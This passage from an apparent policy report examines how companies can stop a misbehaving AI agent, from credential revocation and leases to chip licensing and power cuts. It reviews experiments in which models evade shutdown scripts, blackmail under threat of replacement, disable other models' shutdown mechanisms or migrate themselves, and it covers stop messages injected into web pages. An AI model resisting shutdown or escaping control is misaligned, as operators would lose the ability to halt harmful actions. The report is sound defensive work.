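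Colgan and colleagues instead arrange the options as a ladder of six rungs: monitoring, voluntary disconnection from the network or revocation of credentials, shutdown of the model, shutdown of the facility, compulsory network disconnection, and disconnection from the electricity grid. They put the grid last because it is the least precise and most costly option. The ladder is useful for planning how to escalate, but a higher rung does not always affect more people. Shutting down a popular model for all its users could disrupt far more businesses than closing one small data centre.

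Disconnecting a single chip would be a poor way to stop the invoice agent. Large models commonly run across several chips, which process many customers' requests together. Disconnecting one would interrupt other customers' work, and the laboratory's system would probably send the invoice agent's next request to another server.

Feldgoise and colleagues recommend finding the least disruptive intervention, or combination of interventions, that will halt the incident. They pose four practical questions, which are fairly easy to answer for the invoice agent:

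- Where does the incident originate? In a forged invoice, and possibly in a false account number stored in the agent's memory.
- What is the least disruptive halt that will work? If the retailer knows there is only one forgery, blocking payments to that account may be enough. If it does not know, it should block the payment credential and stop its own agent.
- Who controls the halt, and how can the retailer reach them? The bank controls the credential and the software firm controls the program, so the retailer needs emergency contacts at both.
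- How can anyone verify that it worked? The bank can confirm that it is refusing new orders, and the software firm can confirm that no copy of the program is running.

The rule must also account for time, because a narrow halt that takes ten minutes may allow more harm than a broader one that takes ten seconds. Blocking all the retailer's automatic payments delays payments to some genuine suppliers, but the retailer can usually pay them later the same day, while it may not recover money sent to a fraudster. With payments, it is therefore reasonable to stop everything on one customer's account first and look for the exact fault afterwards.

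Other incidents require different combinations of stop controls. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an internet address, restricting access to the model or disconnecting chips could stop a malicious customer of a commercial model. An agent that has escaped a closed environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader halts and more coordination, because nobody can be sure where it is running.

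### When the agent has started sub-agents

An agent may divide its work among sub-agents, which it starts for particular tasks. If the invoice agent starts ten sub-agents at the end of the month and each makes a payment every five seconds, together they make 7,200 payments an hour. Ending the main agent's session does not necessarily stop them, because each may have its own record of work, its own session with the laboratory and even its own server. If the software firm stops only the sub-agent that paid the forged invoice, the other nine still make 6,480 payments an hour.

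If all ten sub-agents share one payment credential, blocking it is again the quickest way to intervene. A single block stops all their payments, even if nobody knows how many sub-agents exist. If each sub-agent has its own credential, the bank must block every one. A better design would issue the sub-agents' credentials under the main agent's credential, so cancelling the main one cancels the rest.

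To stop the sub-agents themselves, the software firm needs a record of which agent started which. It has to block new sub-agents from starting before it works through the record, or the main agent may replace them as fast as the firm stops them. If the record is incomplete, the firm can halt everything running under the retailer's account, a broader measure that also stops the sub-agents missing from the record.

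The channels between sub-agents also need attention. Sub-agents often receive work through a shared queue or file, so one that survives the shutdown could pick up the forged invoice again. Freezing the queue prevents new assignments, but each sub-agent can still finish its current task. Agents may also communicate through channels that nobody designed for the purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared repository of software components that they were only meant to read. Perez found that none of the surveyed instruments covers such a channel as a place to stop agents.

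### Processors that need permission to run

Stopping an agent through the processors would require chips that stop working without continued permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Each block would control a simple but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and would work as follows:

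1. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser such as a regulator.
2. The authoriser returns a digitally signed licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use an old licence again.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its stored allowance of operations.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the function it controls.

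The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions around them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

The design is a dead man's switch, which acts when a signal stops arriving. Petrie chose it because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are offline, physically shielded and in unknown locations. It is mainly meant to prevent the unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, especially stolen or diverted ones. It would be a slow way to stop an agent, because Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a network failure does not disable legitimate chips. With two days of allowance left, the invoice agent could make another 34,560 payments.

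A shorter interval would stop an agent sooner but make interruptions more likely. In the *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports a suggestion from Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, that each chip should have to receive a signal every minute. That would stop an agent before it made many more payments, but a short fault in the signalling system could also stop whole data centres. Neither design would stop only one agent, because a chip without permission stops all the work on it.

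Nobody can use Petrie's switch today. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. New chips take years to design and manufacture, and replacing older ones takes even longer. According to Perez, export controls currently govern who can acquire the chips but not how they operate.

Such controls also face a political objection. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, argues that earlier proposals for them would raise chipmakers' costs and make users fear that the US government could unilaterally shut down their computers. A European retailer might reasonably share that fear if the only authoriser were American. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve use of the authorisation keys, which would reduce this risk but could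 slow decisions.

### Cutting the power

Cutting power can be simple for someone who controls the building. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable", but that a worldwide one would be almost impossible. Someone would have to find every relevant machine and get its owner to act.

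Colgan and colleagues conclude that US authorities could not lawfully cut an escaped AI system's electricity fast enough. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the authorities would realistically have to go to court. The analysis covers only US law, but several of the physical obstacles would exist in Europe too. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could host an agent are smaller, more numerous and harder to identify. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

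Some sites may depend little on the grid. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026) describes a campus in Utah that is getting four gigawatts of gas generators, more than the electricity demand of Austin, Texas. If a campus can run entirely on its own generators, ordering the electricity company to cut power will not stop it.

Suddenly disconnecting a data centre can affect people far from it. C3, an American climate publication, relays a Reuters report of a surge of excess electricity that forced the grid operator PJM and the utility Dominion Energy to reduce power plant output to avoid the risk of cascading blackouts. Cutting off a large data centre all at once could create a similar imbalance, because power stations would briefly produce more than the remaining customers used.

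Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable hardware and that its developer cannot shut down. In their hypothetical, a firm adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a rented data centre. The agent gains access to hundreds of organisations and sends the firm false logs, and the model's developer has no control over the agent. Even in this case, a power cut will probably fail if the agent can move to other computers before the authorities find it and issue an order.

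Cutting power makes little sense as a response to a forged invoice. Cutting it at the laboratory would leave the software firm's program running, and cutting it at the software firm's data centre could stop many unrelated businesses. It might also damage the logs that investigators need to identify the fraudulent payments.

### Models that anyone can download

A provider cannot remotely stop a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (weights) are public. It can remove its own copy from the internet and withdraw the licence, but existing copies continue to work. The same technical limit would apply if the Commission ordered the provider to withdraw or recall the model. Perez found that none of the surveyed instruments addresses the hubs from which people download models.

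Closed models can create the same problem. In the Brown example, the developer licensed the model for private use and kept no operational control. The ability to shut down a copy depends on who runs it, so a provider that wants to be able to stop its model must keep it on servers it controls or require a remote stop control in every private installation. The second option is weaker if the customer can remove the control.

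If the software firm ran a downloaded model for its invoice agent, the laboratory could no longer help in an emergency, but the retailer's position would otherwise change little. The bank could still block the credential, and the software firm could still stop the program. The firm could also stop the model, which it would now run itself.

Stopping a harmful agent is harder when its operator refuses to do so or cannot be found. If the operator rents computers, the cloud company can suspend its account. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that customers can move to providers in less regulated countries, and that this method does not work on hardware on a company's own premises. Each service the agent uses can still refuse its instructions, as the bank does when it blocks a credential, but the service must first recognise that the instructions come from that agent.

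## Whether agents accept being shut down

Most current AI models stop when an operator tells them to, but in a test of seven models from 2026 none did so every time. The software firm can halt its program even if the model does not comply, but the model's behaviour still matters because an agent can use its tools and credentials to work around a halt.

### Why an agent might avoid interruption

If a system pursues a goal and can predict that a halt would leave the goal unmet, avoiding the halt serves the goal, even if the system has no survival instinct. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the invoice agent is told to clear every invoice by five o'clock, a halt at four would make it fail, and the same would be true of almost any other task.

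To resist shutdown, an agent must also have some understanding that people can stop it and some means of interfering. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which has neither and shuts down whenever its operators want. An agent that reads company messages and runs code may well have both.

This argument explains why agents might resist shutdown, but not how often they will. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals, and that one of them, such as respecting what people want, may outweigh the advantage of staying switched on.

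### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models shutdown as a game between a person and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or presses the off switch.

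Suppose the invoice agent estimates an 80% chance that a batch of invoices is genuine. Paying a genuine batch is worth 10 to the retailer, and paying a forged one costs it 30. The clerk can tell whether a batch is genuine.

| Agent's choice | Genuine (80%) | Forged (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once, bypassing the clerk | +10 | −30 | +2 |
| Propose the payment and wait | +10 (clerk approves) | 0 (clerk stops it) | +8 |
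| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for the person's decision is the agent's best choice because that decision contains information the agent lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

If the clerk decides wrongly in one case in ten, waiting is worth 6.6, still much more than the 2 from paying at once. But if the agent is 99% sure that the invoices are genuine, then with the same error rate paying at once is worth 9.6 and waiting only about 8.9, so the agent does better by bypassing the clerk. Bypassing a human would sometimes be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

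If a robot's estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait for the person's decision is Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·P(C). E[π′] measures how closely the person's decisions follow the action's real value, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits when Δ is positive, which is more likely when the robot is uncertain and the person's judgement is good. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends this analysis to a robot that learns the person's preferences from what the person communicates. If the person's judgement is imperfect, such a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

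A robot that is too unsure of what people want becomes less useful, so designers can't just add more uncertainty. The game also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself. Ordinary training does not guarantee that an agent built on a language model will behave like the robot in the game.

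### Theorems about learning and preference

Interruptions can also teach an agent behaviour that its operator did not intend. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, an operator shuts it down and carries it inside. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although the operator only meant to keep it dry.

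Orseau and Armstrong prove that some learning methods avoid this bias in the long run. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so a forced stop does not distort the estimate. Sarsa, a similar method, learns from whatever action followed, including a forced one, so it acquires the bias. A small change removes it. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which include most reinforcement learning for language models, can be fixed as easily.

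Thornley's three theorems concern an agent that has already finished training. In plain words:

- An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. An agent that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed.
- An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- An agent patient enough to be useful will accept costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the higher the costs it will accept.

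The theorems depend on conditions that look harmless, and Thornley presents them partly to show designers which assumptions they could try to break. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens after it has interfered with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad finds this implausible once somebody has asked the agent to stop, because the request suggests that the person has noticed a danger, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent between obeying and disobeying. This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as forecasts, but it assumes that training has made the agent care about people's wishes, which only experiments can show. Thorstad is also mainly disputing that shutdown resistance supports fears of an existential catastrophe. An agent that merely kept making payments after being asked to stop would already be a problem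 for the retailer.

### The maths-problem experiment

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested thirteen models in an experiment that Thorstad calls the most comprehensive of its kind. Each model solved a series of maths problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

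According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Adding that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

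The high initial rates are less alarming than they look, because the models had a task and no instruction to allow the shutdown. Grok 4's 72% is more worrying, since a software firm would probably put one sensible sentence about shutdown in the agent's instructions and assume that was enough.

### How much ambiguous instructions explain

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a write-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions. They ran each version 1,000 times.

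| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to submit answers early, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of runs. The clarified instructions also worked every time on o3 and o4-mini. The team found that the model's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the failures in the original version and in 89% of the much rarer failures after an advance instruction.

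This is strong evidence that the models in this test mostly failed to work out which instruction had priority. The result for the "wiped and replaced" version is especially hard to reconcile with a powerful drive to survive. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most under clearer instructions. They also found that Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than theirs, even in their version of the test. So compliance depends on phrasing that a company could easily get wrong, and they do not claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

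One reader replied under the post that the experiment still shows the reasoning that worries researchers, in which the model recognises that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing and acts on that. An explicit instruction can outweigh this reasoning in one situation, but nobody can write an instruction for every situation in advance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that their fix is a patch. They think the behaviour could cause accidents but is only weak evidence that a model is pursuing its own agenda. This distinction matters more for predicting what future models will do than for the clerk, who needs the payments to stop in either case.

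Other experiments are harder to explain by conflicting instructions. Another reader of the post quotes an Anthropic study in which most models resorted to blackmail in a fictional company when they faced replacement, even without an explicit goal. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which models protected one another. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism when the two had a good history. Google DeepMind researchers had found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. However, Dawn Song, one of the Californian researchers, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language. If the invoice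 agent has sub-agents, it would therefore be unwise to make the main agent responsible for stopping them.

### Results for models from 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu, Thornley and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models responded to shutdown requests inserted into recordings of agents at work. It used 150 software tasks and sessions, six kinds of request and ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. Each request carried a digital signature, and the model could ask a controller to check whether the request came from the authorised operator.

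The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In recorded sessions with real developers, the figure was 1.4%. Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests without the signature check. In other tests, they hid fake shutdown requests in files and database results that the agent had to read. The agent was supposed to ignore these requests. The Terminal-Bench results show why authentication matters.

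| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

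If a model can't check who sent a shutdown request, one that readily obeys its operator also tends to obey a stranger. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for most of the fake requests, so anyone who can send the retailer a PDF might be able to halt its payments. Qwen and Fable 5 almost never stopped for a fake one but ignored many genuine requests.

The signature check helps with both problems, but it does not guarantee compliance. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the controller had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. In some responses, the model treated a warning about its token budget (the amount of text it may process) as a reason to hurry, although the warning explicitly told it to stop. In 77% of failures in the tests without a signature check,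 the model continued the task without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who looks only for refusals would miss most of these failures.

These rates are far below those in the maths-problem experiment, but the two tests measure different things. Biyani and colleagues gave the models a clear request and an explicit way to stop, and blocked any commands the models proposed. They did not test whether an agent would prevent a request from reaching it or sabotage a shutdown mechanism. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models, acting as judges, rated the benchmark sessions as very likely to be evaluations and the developer sessions as less obviously so. All the tasks involved software, so the results may not apply to an agent that pays invoices.

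One report suggests that agents can plan around a shutdown in everyday use, not only in tests. According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report on a disclosure by OpenAI, a model working as a research assistant read in a company chat that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an external job to restart itself, but instead saved handover notes, warned a researcher and asked for a missing access key. It then used the key to change its own configuration and move itself to the new environment. OpenAI's Marcus Williams did not consider this misaligned behaviour but warned that such preparations could make other incidents more severe.

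A conscientious colleague would do much of this. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that an agent should prepare for a scheduled interruption so that it disrupts its tasks as little as possible. In an emergency, though, an agent that can move itself to another environment may keep running there after the operator stops the original instance.

### Text that tells an agent to stop

A website or supplier that encounters a harmful agent usually has no access to its program or model, but may be able to place text where the agent will read it. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, test this idea with KILLBENCH, a benchmark of 550 harmful requests to web-browsing agents for tasks such as collecting personal data and scanning for security holes. They put a stop message into the second page each agent visited and measured how often the agent halted immediately, excluding runs in which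 it had already refused on its own.

AutoGuard is hidden text that an automated search optimised to make models judge their own task illegitimate. It stopped 47.1% of runs on average, compared with 46.3% for a handwritten command hidden in the page, 22.6% for a legal warning, and 3.7% for a string of characters optimised against one particular model.

The differences between models were just as large. In the basic set-up, the handwritten command stopped OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 96.6% of runs and xAI's Grok-4.3 in 89.4%. On average across all messages and set-ups, GPT-5.2 stopped in 46.2% of runs, Qwen3.6 in 25.7% and Google's Gemma4 in 8.9%. A version of Qwen3.5 with its safety training removed still stopped in 19.0% of runs, but the legal warning had almost no effect on it.

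These figures overstate how well the method would work as an emergency control, because Lee and colleagues ensured that every agent still running would see the stop message. A real agent may never open the page that contains it, or may cut the text before the model receives it. An operator can also instruct the agent in advance to ignore stop messages. In tests with such instructions, AutoGuard's success rate fell to 16.4% and the handwritten command's to 7.7%. The method also relies on the same weakness as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Stop messages are therefore less likely to work as developers protect their models better against such attacks.

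The messages also stop agents that are doing nothing wrong. GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of a set of harmless tasks without any message, 22.0% with AutoGuard and only 0.8% with the handwritten command. Lee and colleagues tested only this model on harmless tasks and ran each combination once, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance. A website might accept blocking harmless agents on a page that exports customer records, but the software firm has no reason to, since it can stop its own program directly.

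### What this means for the design

Training a model to accept shutdown is worthwhile because it makes an ordinary stop more likely to work and reduces the chance that the agent will use its tools to resist it. One experimental approach trains agents to have no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. Thorstad reports that it worked well in simple grid-based simulations but objects that it sacrifices performance, because an agent can often do more good by continuing. Clear instructions also help and take almost no effort to write. The software firm should state that a stop command overrides every task and explain what the agent must do in response.

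Neither measure can serve as the shutdown mechanism. If the firm sends a stop request to 1,000 agents and 0.3% ignore it, three keep working, and the firm may not know which. The program should therefore check the stop command's signature itself and then stop executing the model's proposals, whatever the model returns. It can also pass the request to the model, as long as the halt does not wait for an answer. The model's reply that it has stopped is not proof, because copies or queued payments may still be active.

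The agent must also be unable to alter or bypass the control. The invoice agent needs permission to read invoices and propose payments, but not to change its hosting settings, create scheduled jobs, issue credentials or edit the list of blocked sessions. Staff should not grant such access merely because the agent asks for it, as OpenAI's research assistant asked for its missing key. Blocking the payment credential at the bank meets both conditions, because the bank refuses the order on computers that the agent cannot alter.

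Perez warns that a sufficiently capable system could strategically avoid being interrupted, so the separation needs testing against an agent that tries to defeat it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

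## How a downstream company invokes a shutdown

A downstream company can stop an agent quickly if the companies that run its parts have agreed beforehand on a stop command, an authenticated instruction to halt a specified session, agent, account or model. The command works best with a lease, a permission to keep working that expires unless someone renews it, so that the agent stops even if the command never arrives. Most of the technical pieces exist, but current products rarely combine them, so the retailer in the invoice example would have to ask for them in its contract with the software firm.

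### From request to record

Suppose the real supplier phones the clerk, who realises that the agent has paid a forged invoice and presses a stop button in the software firm's product. The command then goes through eight steps:

1. The button creates a request that names the agent, the action wanted, the reason and the time. It also contains a number that the system will never use again.
2. The clerk proves their identity, ideally with a passkey, a private key that stays inside a phone or computer and signs the request.
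3. The software firm's stop service checks the clerk's authority against a list that the retailer has drawn up. The clerk may stop the retailer's agent but nobody else's.
4. The clerk chooses the scope, for example one session or the whole agent. If the clerk chooses nothing, the service stops the whole agent.
5. The service delivers the command to everything that has to act on it, including the agent's program, its sub-agents and the laboratory.
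6. Each recipient enforces the command. The program stops executing the model's proposals, and the laboratory refuses further requests from those sessions.
7. Each recipient confirms that it has done so, and the retailer checks with the bank that no new payment orders are arriving.
8. The service records who ordered the stop, its scope, and the time of every step, in a log that the agent cannot change.

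The software firm sends the laboratory a separate command, signed with the firm's own key. The clerk never contacts the laboratory, which probably doesn't know the retailer exists. Meanwhile, the retailer can block the payment credential at the bank without waiting for either company.

A repeated stop command should have no further effect, so that the service can keep sending it until every recipient confirms. Restarting the agent should require a different command and preferably a different person.

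### Choosing the scope

| Scope | What stops in the invoice case | Who should be able to order it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Work on the forged invoice | Retailer | Other sessions may be paying other forgeries |
| Agent | All the retailer's invoice processing | Retailer | Genuine suppliers wait for their money |
| Account | Every agent the retailer rents from the firm | Retailer | Agents that make no payments stop too |
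| Pattern of use | Payments to the fraudster's account, for all the firm's customers | Software firm | Someone must define the pattern accurately |
| Model version | Every agent that runs on that version | Laboratory | Many unrelated businesses stop |

The software firm uses "account" to mean one customer, but the laboratory usually uses it to mean the software firm itself. An account-level stop at the laboratory would then halt the agents of all the firm's customers.

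A stop by pattern of use is useful against fraud, because whoever forged one invoice has probably sent similar ones to other companies. The retailer should be able to report the pattern but not to halt other customers' payments by itself.

A company can limit a shutdown to particular users, agents or sessions only if its records distinguish them from the rest. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company could not sort its users by nationality and, as Perez recounts, withdrew the models from everyone. To avoid a similar problem on a smaller scale, the software firm should attach a code for the customer, agent and session to every request it sends to the laboratory. The code can be random, so the laboratory need not learn the retailer's name.

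Identifiers would also help companies outside this chain. The bank may notice a suspicious series of orders without knowing that an agent sent them or whom to call. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information about it, partly because it may be unclear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) includes identifiers in a wider set of shared systems for tracing agents' actions and remedying harm.

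In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren builds on this work and argues that agents should carry identifiers that other systems can verify, because providers currently cannot reconstruct which agents took part in an interaction. Nugteren also recommends piloting the methods before standardizing them.

Few agents identify themselves reliably. Of the 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), seven published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them, and six used settings that made them look like ordinary browser traffic. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed each web request, which lets the receiving site check where it came from. With a verified identifier, the bank knows whom to call, but the identifier doesn't oblige anyone to answer, and a fraudster can leave it out of their own agent.

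### Delivering the command

The stop service usually pushes the command to each recipient as soon as someone has approved it. Companies can borrow many of the technical methods from standards for cancelling people's access to software.

OAuth is a common method of giving a program limited access to another service. The program receives a token, a string of characters that it sends with each request. The 2013 standard for OAuth token revocation gives programs a uniform way to send the issuing server a request to invalidate a token. The retailer's bank could use the same method to withdraw the agent's payment token, though the change may reach some services later than others.

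Revoking a token quickly matters more when the token is easy to copy. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for giving agents keys that cannot leave their hardware, describes agents' current credentials as "exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". Anyone who holds such a secret can use it, so someone with a copy can still use it after the original program is stopped.

The OpenID Shared Signals Framework helps companies notify each other of a revocation. One company's server sends the others a signed notice, for instance that a session has ended. It can push the notice, or the other companies can poll for it by checking at intervals. The framework covers the notice and its delivery, but not what happens inside the receiving company.

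An agent can keep acting after a receiver acknowledges that its session has been revoked, as Liu, Yu and Zhang found in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026). They set up two receivers, each connected to four gateways, which are checkpoints that decide whether an agent may use a tool. When they revoked the agent's session, both receivers acknowledged and stored the notice, but the researchers had blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. Those four gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, and every call changed a file or a database. This happened in all 30 repetitions on each of two separate deployments.

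The researchers chose to cut off half the gateways, so the proportion of almost exactly half does not show how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment does show that a sender who sees only acknowledgements cannot tell a complete stop from one that leaves half the agent's tools working. Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed enforcement and independent checks have found no further effects during a set period.

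Another test used an agent that could react to what happened. When all the gateways enforced the revocation, they refused all 31 of the agent's further calls. When the notice failed to reach them, the agent made 344 more calls, which changed 145 things. The invoice agent would similarly carry on through any payment route that nobody had closed.

### Enforcing it in the program

The stop functions in common development tools may also fail. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including OpenAI's Agents SDK and Microsoft's Agent Framework. The tests used very small programs with no language model, so that the results depended only on the frameworks. None of the six fully provided what its stop controls implied. In some cases, an action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled, typically because a separate thread was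 already carrying it out. In others, an action finished after a reported timeout.

Approval steps had a related weakness. When two actions ran side by side and only one needed approval, all five frameworks with an approval step carried out the other without waiting. A clerk who paused the agent to check a suspicious invoice could find that it had paid a related one in the meantime. The fault did not appear in realistic customer-service tasks, because the models changed records one at a time, but text planted by an attacker could trigger it every time.

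Khan built a gate, outside the framework, that every action must pass through before it takes effect. It blocked every fault found in the tests and added about a millisecond per action. The gate works only if no tool can bypass it. In the invoice case, the software firm could put the gate between its program and the bank and keep the payment credential in the gate, so that the program never holds it.

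### Why a lease works when the signal is lost

A network fault that cuts off the agent's gate also blocks the stop command, and Liu and colleagues note that no protocol can deliver a revocation to an unreachable gateway. A lease removes the need to deliver one. The stop service gives the gate permission to send payments for 60 seconds, and the gate requests a new permission every 20 seconds. Once someone has ordered a stop, the service refuses to renew. If the gate receives no response, its permission expires by its own clock.

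Many simple kill switches let the agent keep running when the switch fails. In the sample code in Hemingway's (2026) *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, an agent checks an external setting before each action. The setting is outside the agent's reach, as it should be, but if it is missing, the first version of the code lets the agent continue. Hemingway presents the code as an experiment and recommends controls that stop the agent when they fail. If a company copied the sample unchanged, its switch could fail without anyone noticing.

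We can calculate the difference for the invoice agent, which begins a payment every five seconds. The calculation assumes that monitoring detects the problem 30 seconds after the first bad payment, deciding by automatic rule takes 1 second, delivery takes 2 seconds and each payment takes 20 seconds to complete.

| | Command arrives | Command is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
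| Decision | 1 second | 1 second |
| Delivery, or remaining life of the lease | 2 seconds | Up to 60 seconds |
| Payments stop starting after | 33 seconds | At most 91 seconds |
| Payments begun by then | About 7 | About 19 |
| Last payment finishes within | 53 seconds | 111 seconds |

In either case, about four payments will be in progress when the halt takes effect. Without a lease, payments would continue after a lost command until somebody noticed.

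The 91 seconds is the worst case. The gate renews its permission every 20 seconds, so it has 40 to 60 seconds left when the service stops renewing, and payments would end after 71 to 91 seconds. A 10-second lease would cut the maximum to 41 seconds and about nine payments, but any network fault longer than 10 seconds would then halt every healthy agent the service controls. With a 60-second lease, the gate can keep working through a fault of about 40 seconds, which seems a reasonable compromise for invoices. An agent that trades shares might need a much shorter lease, and one that drafts letters could have a longer one.

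Ten sub-agents, each paying at the same rate, could start about 190 payments in 91 seconds. The permission should therefore also limit the number of payments, say to 20 per lease across all sub-agents. This limit works without a signal or detection, but the software firm has to set it high enough for a busy day.

A lease protects only against a failed connection between the stop service and the gate. If the clerk's request never reaches the service, the service will keep renewing the lease, so the clerk also needs an emergency telephone number and a direct way to block the credential at the bank. The agent must not be able to issue renewals or change the gate's clock. The software firm should use both the pushed command, which is faster, and the lease, which limits the damage when the push fails.

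### Passing the stop to sub-agents

A stop should end everything that depends on the permission it withdraws. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a contractual framework for controlling agents, describes a "legal kill switch" that invalidates every credential derived from the revoked one, including those of sub-agents. This depends on each service checking whether the original credential is still valid, and at most partly on the agent's cooperation.

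A sub-agent's lease, or temporary permission, should also expire no later than that of the agent that started it. Otherwise, the main agent could issue its sub-agents 60-second leases just before its own expires, allowing them to continue for almost another minute. If those sub-agents could start sub-agents too, the delay would grow with each generation.

A sub-agent may also serve more than one customer. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, consider a worker that acts on the authority of two parties. If one party withdraws its authority, deleting the worker would also stop its valid work for the other. Leaving it running could let the work that the first party had authorised continue under the other's authority. The worker should continue only with tasks that the remaining party has independently authorised. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for cancelling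 individual links in a chain of agents, has a similar aim.

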